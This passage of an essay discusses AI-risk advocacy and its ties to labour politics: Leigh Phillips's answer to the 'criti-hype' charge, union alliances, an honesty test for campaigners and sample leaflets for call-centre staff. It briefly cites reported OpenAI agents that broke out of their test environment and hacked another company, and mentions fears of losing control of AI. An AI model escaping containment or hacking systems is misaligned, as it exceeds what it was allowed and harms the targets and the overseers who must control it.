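Leigh Phillips answered the criti-hype charge in Jacobin in September 2026. Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has oversold technologies before, such as cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that many predicted apocalypses never came. But Phillips notes that there were real wolves in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and concludes that people should examine the evidence for each new warning. For AI, Phillips points to the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, and to warnings from people who don't profit from AI hype, including independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England.

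Phillips is right that a company's motives don't show whether its product is dangerous. The escape also weakens Seymour's argument about goals, because a system that breaks into computers is a problem whatever is or isn't going on inside it, just as a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. None of this proves that extinction is likely, and the Bank of England's governor was talking about banks. But Phillips claims only that the dangers could be far greater than the sceptics admit.

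Phillips's practical conclusion suits an alliance. He wants both organised labour and state regulation to address AI's dangers, without treating whistleblowers as industry stooges or construction workers as class traitors. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, offers a similar basis for cooperation. Lovely blames present harms and possible catastrophes on the same causes: competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. A trade unionist can accept that diagnosis and still doubt the claims about superintelligence. Such doubt can make an alliance harder, though. Merchant said that Bernie Sanders's remarks about existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left.

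### A short honesty test

Advocates can avoid much of the suspicion, and deserve to, if they can answer yes to three questions:

1. Do we believe what we are saying about jobs?
2. Have we told people what worries us most?
3. Have we said what our policy will not do for workers?

Beginning with jobs is compatible with all three. The Future of Life Institute's launch announcement for the Pro-Human AI Declaration quotes the institute's president on harm to children and lost jobs, but the Declaration openly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Humans in Control, a new grassroots group, names employment and data centres alongside catastrophic risks and loss of control. Sherman's GuardRailNow asks donors to help "Prevent Human Extinction", so anyone who looks it up can see that his other topics lead to extinction risk.

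PauseAI's page does well on the second question, since it raises extinction in plain words. It does less well on the third, because it says that the campaign won't save any one job but not that a pause would leave today's software on sale, which a worried accountant also needs to know. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to let unemployment build up would fail the second question, because it depends on workers not knowing what some of their allies are doing.

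Suppose that a group founded to prevent extinction hands this invented leaflet to call-centre staff:

> AI will take your job by 2028. A pause on AI will save it. Sign today.

The date is a guess, the group's main worry is missing, and a pause wouldn't stop the employer from using a model that already exists. An honest version could read:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that can do almost any job, including yours. Nobody knows how soon they will succeed, or whether they will. Our biggest fear is that people will lose control of these systems and the systems could kill us all. We want a pause on training more powerful AI. A pause would not stop your employer from using the AI already on sale, so you could still lose your job. It might protect work that AI can't do yet, while it lasts.

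If the group also supports a law on layoffs or bargaining rights, it can add a line about that, but it shouldn't hint at such support otherwise.

A leaflet that is open about the group's concern with catastrophic risk is longer than one about jobs alone and gives call-centre staff less reason to sign on the spot. Those who do sign will know what they have supported, and a reporter who looks into the group's founders will find little that isn't already in the leaflet. Nobody has measured how many signatures the group would lose by being open. It may not lose many, since the most successful script in the Engagious focus groups also moved openly from jobs to catastrophe.
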